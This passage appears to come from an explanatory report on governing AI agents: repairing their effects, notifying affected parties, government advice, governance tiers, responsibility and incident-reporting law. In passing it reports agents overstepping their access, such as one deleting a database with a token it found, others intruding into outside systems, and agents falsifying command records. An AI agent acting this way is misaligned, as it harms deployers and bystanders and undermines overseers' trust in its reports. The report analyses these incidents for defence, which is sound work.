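*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always return an agent's context to an earlier point by cutting off the later text, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on other systems. When an effect can't be reversed, the deployer may still be able to compensate for it by taking a new action, such as issuing a refund, that offsets the harm without erasing it. Database designers have used compensation since the 1980s for long transactions that they couldn't simply cancel.

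*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool declare in advance how to reverse its actions, who has the authority to do so, what compensation would cost and how long reversal remains possible. These details matter because an agent may have permission to delete a volume but not to restore it, and a provider may keep the deleted data for only 48 hours. The proposal treats disclosure separately.

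| Effect | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted storage volume | Rollback, if the provider still holds the data | The disruption before recovery |
| False entry in a register | Rollback to the earlier value | Copies, and decisions based on them |
| Payment to a fraudster | Compensation by the bank, an insurer or the deployer | The fraudster may keep the money |
| Misleading email to a customer | Compensation by sending a correction | Anything the customer did before reading it |
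| Leaked password | Compensation by replacing it | Anything an attacker did with it first |
| Leaked medical record | Neither can restore secrecy | The recipient's knowledge |

The order of repairs matters too. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs each action and undoes the most recent first. If an agent registered a supplier, placed an order and then paid for it, the system would seek a refund, cancel the order and then remove the supplier. Removing the supplier first could leave an order and a payment with no supplier on record. The system works from the log and doesn't rely on a model to plan the recovery, which is sensible when the model has just gone wrong. But if other people have since changed the same records, undoing the agent's changes could overwrite their work, so someone may still have to check each reversal.

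### Notifying others

Published response plans usually put notification last. The US guide does too, and its notification step covers affected parties, any authorities that the law requires organisations to inform, and the public where appropriate. But a deployer can't revoke another company's passwords or clean its databases, so waiting to notify that company until its own investigation is complete gives the damage more time to spread. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent entered the Medicare system. An early notice can be short, but it needs to include which systems the agent reached, when, with which credentials, and what it may have left behind. The deployer can send the rest as the trace continues.

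## Deciding where to use agents and who answers for them

A deployer that is tracing false records and warning other companies is dealing with the results of the earlier decision to give an agent that job and that much access. Governments have published advice on this decision, and a few laws now require someone to report the worst outcomes.

### The advice from five governments

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is the closest thing to a shared government policy on agents, though organisations don't have to follow it. The agencies tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They advise starting with a clearly defined task, adding access and autonomy in stages, and withdrawing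 them after failures. They also suggest asking whether the work needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be better than automating it.

Caution is warranted partly because, according to the agencies, gaps in current testing methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until methods and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

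The guidance isn't fully consistent with its own rule of using agents only for low-risk tasks. It opens by noting that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, and it later recommends controls for high-stakes actions, which a deployer following the rule would hardly need. The most sensible reading is that low-risk use is the default and the other controls are for organisations that depart from it, but the agencies don't explain when departing from it is justified.

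One of the controls the guidance recommends, approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, looks weak. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between agents is therefore less reassuring than it seems, even if they run on different models.

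An agent's assigned task is also a poor guide to risk. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine work in a test environment, which most people would have called low-risk. The danger came from the token it found. A deployer that wants to follow the advice should apply it to everything the agent could do with its access, as well as to the assigned task.

### How organisations use agents

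Much current practice is close to the advice. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found two common patterns in mid-2026. Inside organisations, agents do work that staff or software can check, such as writing code, researching a question or arranging meetings. Agents that deal with outsiders usually have narrow, high-volume jobs. They turn submitted documents into structured data, or answer customers from approved sources and decline when no source covers the question. Reid and colleagues thank only ten people for these consultations, so practice in other industries may differ.

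Some uses go well beyond low-risk tasks. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has trialled agents that detect unplanned outages and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. Consumers can run open-ended agents such as OpenClaw without approval from a risk department.

The case for wider use is that stronger controls can make up for higher stakes. Reid and colleagues let the deployer decide which controls a use requires and whether they are enough. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that some skilled users who tolerate more risk may use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work. Refusing to use an agent can also do harm. If a telephone network is down, customers may be unable to call for help while engineers look for the fault without one.

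This argument is strongest when the controls work regardless of what the model outputs. If an agent can move an application between machines but has no permission to delete one, the damage from its worst mistake is limited, even on a critical network. The agencies have the better argument when only a monitor or a busy reviewer can stop the agent from taking an irreversible action, because both miss too much.

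### Three tiers of governance

A deployer also needs to know how much of the system it can control. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed or a platform has set. Open environments have no central authority, and any shared standards are voluntary.

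The table applies the tiers to the problem of stopping a compromised agent.

| Tier | Example | What the deployer can stop alone | What needs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | An insurer's own claims-processing agents | Any agent, message or credential in the system | Repairing a flaw in a model that another company developed |
| Federated | Buyers' and sellers' agents on one marketplace | Its own agents and its own participation | Suspending another member's agent, reading its logs or changing the rules |
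| Open | An agent that deals with strangers' agents on the web | Its own agents and its own contact with others | Stopping a stranger's agent, or setting up a common way to identify agents |

The insurer's position is the simplest, even if a vendor runs the model. In that case, Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The insurer can switch the agent off, but only the model's developer can retrain it.

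Suppose a manufacturer buys parts through a marketplace, and one supplier's agent starts confirming deliveries that never happened. The manufacturer can stop relying on those confirmations once it notices. Other buyers will keep trusting them until the supplier or the marketplace acts, and the supplier may delay if the false confirmations bring in money. The marketplace therefore needs rules, set in advance, for who can suspend an agent, how quickly, and who may see the logs.

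Reid and colleagues recommend that deployers in an open environment start from distrust, containing and verifying every interaction. Public infrastructure such as a registry of agent identities would make this easier, but a registry is useful only if many organisations join it, which a single deployer can't bring about.

A deployment can also change tier without the deployer noticing. A shop that runs every agent in its customer-service system may think it has singular governance. If a customer then sends their own agent to ask for a refund, the system includes an agent the shop doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues warn about this mistake and report that consumers' agents are starting to appear in such services. This doesn't quite fit their statement that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there, since here the customer made the choice.

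### Who is responsible for what

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared among five kinds of actor. Its brief recommends matching each actor's guidance to the parts of the system that actor directly controls. The PocketOS deletion shows how this works in practice.

| Actor | Role in the Forum's brief | Role in the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anticipate likely uses, assess general risks and improve defences against injection and poisoned memory | Anthropic developed the model that chose to delete the volume |
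| Tool or harness provider | Supply components for others to integrate | Cursor supplied the harness that carried out the model's request |
| Deployer | Isolate the agent, restrict its access, monitor it, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs where appropriate | PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it |
| Third party that the agent deals with | Possibly detect how much authority an agent has | Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume at once |
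| User | Choose the agent's task and permissions | PocketOS's founder, who was also the deployer |

The principle is reasonable. Anthropic could not have known that a PocketOS file contained a token, and PocketOS couldn't retrain Claude. But several of these companies could have prevented the deletion, and each could say that another should have done so first.

The brief's list is also uneven, giving the deployer five specific practices to draw on but only describing what tool and harness providers supply. The Forum represents AI developers, so it has some interest in how the work is divided. The list omits the car rental customers, who never dealt with the agent and could not protect themselves.

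Shared responsibility works better if somebody has to answer for each agent. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or organisation to be answerable for an agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. The joint guidance similarly tells deployers to name a risk owner and to define legal accountability in their policies. In its example, several agents together approve a wrong payment. Each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so the company can't tell which component caused the error, but a named owner would still have to answer for the payment.

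### Where contracts and law leave gaps

An internal policy binds only the organisation that wrote it. The Forum's brief does not discuss contracts, legal liability or compensation, so it leaves open who pays when one actor does its part badly.

Companies can use contracts to settle among themselves who answers for an agent's actions. A deployer can ask its suppliers for prompt notice of a breach, access to logs and a phone contact who is available at night. But the person harmed may have no contract with anyone responsible. The rental customers had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic, and Hugging Face had not agreed to any part of OpenAI's test.

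Such a victim has to rely on general law, and a right to compensation is of little use until the victim can establish whose agent it was. Hugging Face could not do this when it went to the police. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may help show how far existing law reaches.

### Who has to report an incident

Reporting laws written specifically for AI mostly bind developers. The table shows the legal position in December 2026 and draws on *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

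| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | Probably little practical effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Applies |
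| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | The state | Not yet running | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The 15-day limit under Article 73 starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, draft EU guidance treats an incident as serious if a high-risk system causes, or could cause, a death or major harm to someone's health. Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and major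 harm to property or the environment also count.

Many summaries say Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the date the AI Act became generally applicable. A week before that date, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties attached to them. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

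Article 73 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. It therefore seems to be formally in force but to have little practical effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, written before the amendment passed, also included incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that in summer 2026 the Commission still had not published its final guidance on Article 73, and several countries had not appointed the authorities that would supervise these systems.

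Article 55 covers the models behind many agents. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. After the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the office will receive serious-incident reports from the providers it supervises. A developer that sells a high-risk agent running on its own model would therefore report serious incidents to the office once the high-risk duties begin.

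California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. O’Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

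Few of the incidents described so far would qualify. Neither the database deletions nor the Hugging Face intrusion injured anyone. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' falsified command records in the Hugging Face case count as deceiving the developer. CalMatters (2025) reports that fines can reach $1 million per violation of the safety frameworks that the law requires developers to publish. Members of the public can also report incidents, so an affected company could itself notify the state.

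Deployers have fewer duties under these laws. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, but it is among the postponed provisions. An employer that builds its own recruitment agent may have the duties of both provider and deployer, because the Act counts an organisation as a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name.

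Other laws can apply to an incident whether or not an agent caused it. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that EU financial firms must report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Data-protection law may require a report if an agent exposes personal data. But if an ordinary company's invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company probably would not have to report the payment under any of the AI laws in the table.

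### A decision about one agent

Suppose a building supplies company wants an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. It receives 600 a month, and staff spend five minutes on each, or 50 hours a month. The proposed agent would read the accounts inbox, update the supplier register, pay invoices of up to $20,000 and email suppliers about discrepancies. The figures are invented, but an agent would typically need this access to do the whole job.

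Anyone who knows this agent's address can send it text, and the agent has the authority to change records, move money and write to outsiders. It also has access to every supplier's prices, though it needs only one supplier's prices to check an invoice.

**Worst irreversible action.** A false entry in the register could cost the company more than the $20,000 payment limit. If the company pays one supplier $15,000 a week and the supplier complains after four missed payments, $60,000 has gone to the wrong account without any payment exceeding the limit. False entries for ten such suppliers would cost $600,000. The bank may recover some of the money, but the company would probably still owe the real suppliers. An email that reveals one supplier's prices to a competitor is a smaller loss, but nobody can recall it.

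Employees use the agent's register when they pay by hand, auditors treat it as correct, and suppliers depend on it to get paid. None of them would see the email that led to a change to it.

The finance team can halt the agent and revoke its payment credential, but only the bank can try to recover a completed transfer. Some invoices may also come from suppliers' own agents, which the company can ignore but can't switch off, so it doesn't fully control the exchange.

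The company should reject this design because it can get most of the benefit without giving an agent any power to pay. Most invoices need the same steps, so a conventional program can call a model once to extract the details and then compare them with the order. If the amount and the registered account match, the program schedules the payment for the next working day. Only an employee can change bank details, and only after phoning the number already on file.

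An agent is useful for the invoices that don't match, because each one needs a different investigation. The company can let it read the relevant order and delivery records and suggest an explanation to an employee, who decides what to do. The agent can't make payments, edit the register or send email.

If one invoice in ten fails to match and still takes five minutes, staff spend five hours a month on them. Five changes of bank details at 15 minutes each add another hour and a quarter. The work falls from 50 hours a month to a little over six, and the original design could have saved at most those remaining six hours.

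The remaining agent still might not satisfy the five governments' advice, because invoices contain confidential prices. A hijacked agent could also persuade an employee to approve a bad invoice, but it would then have to get past a check on the account number. The finance manager, whom the company has named as the agent's owner, can switch it off without stopping the other 540 payments.
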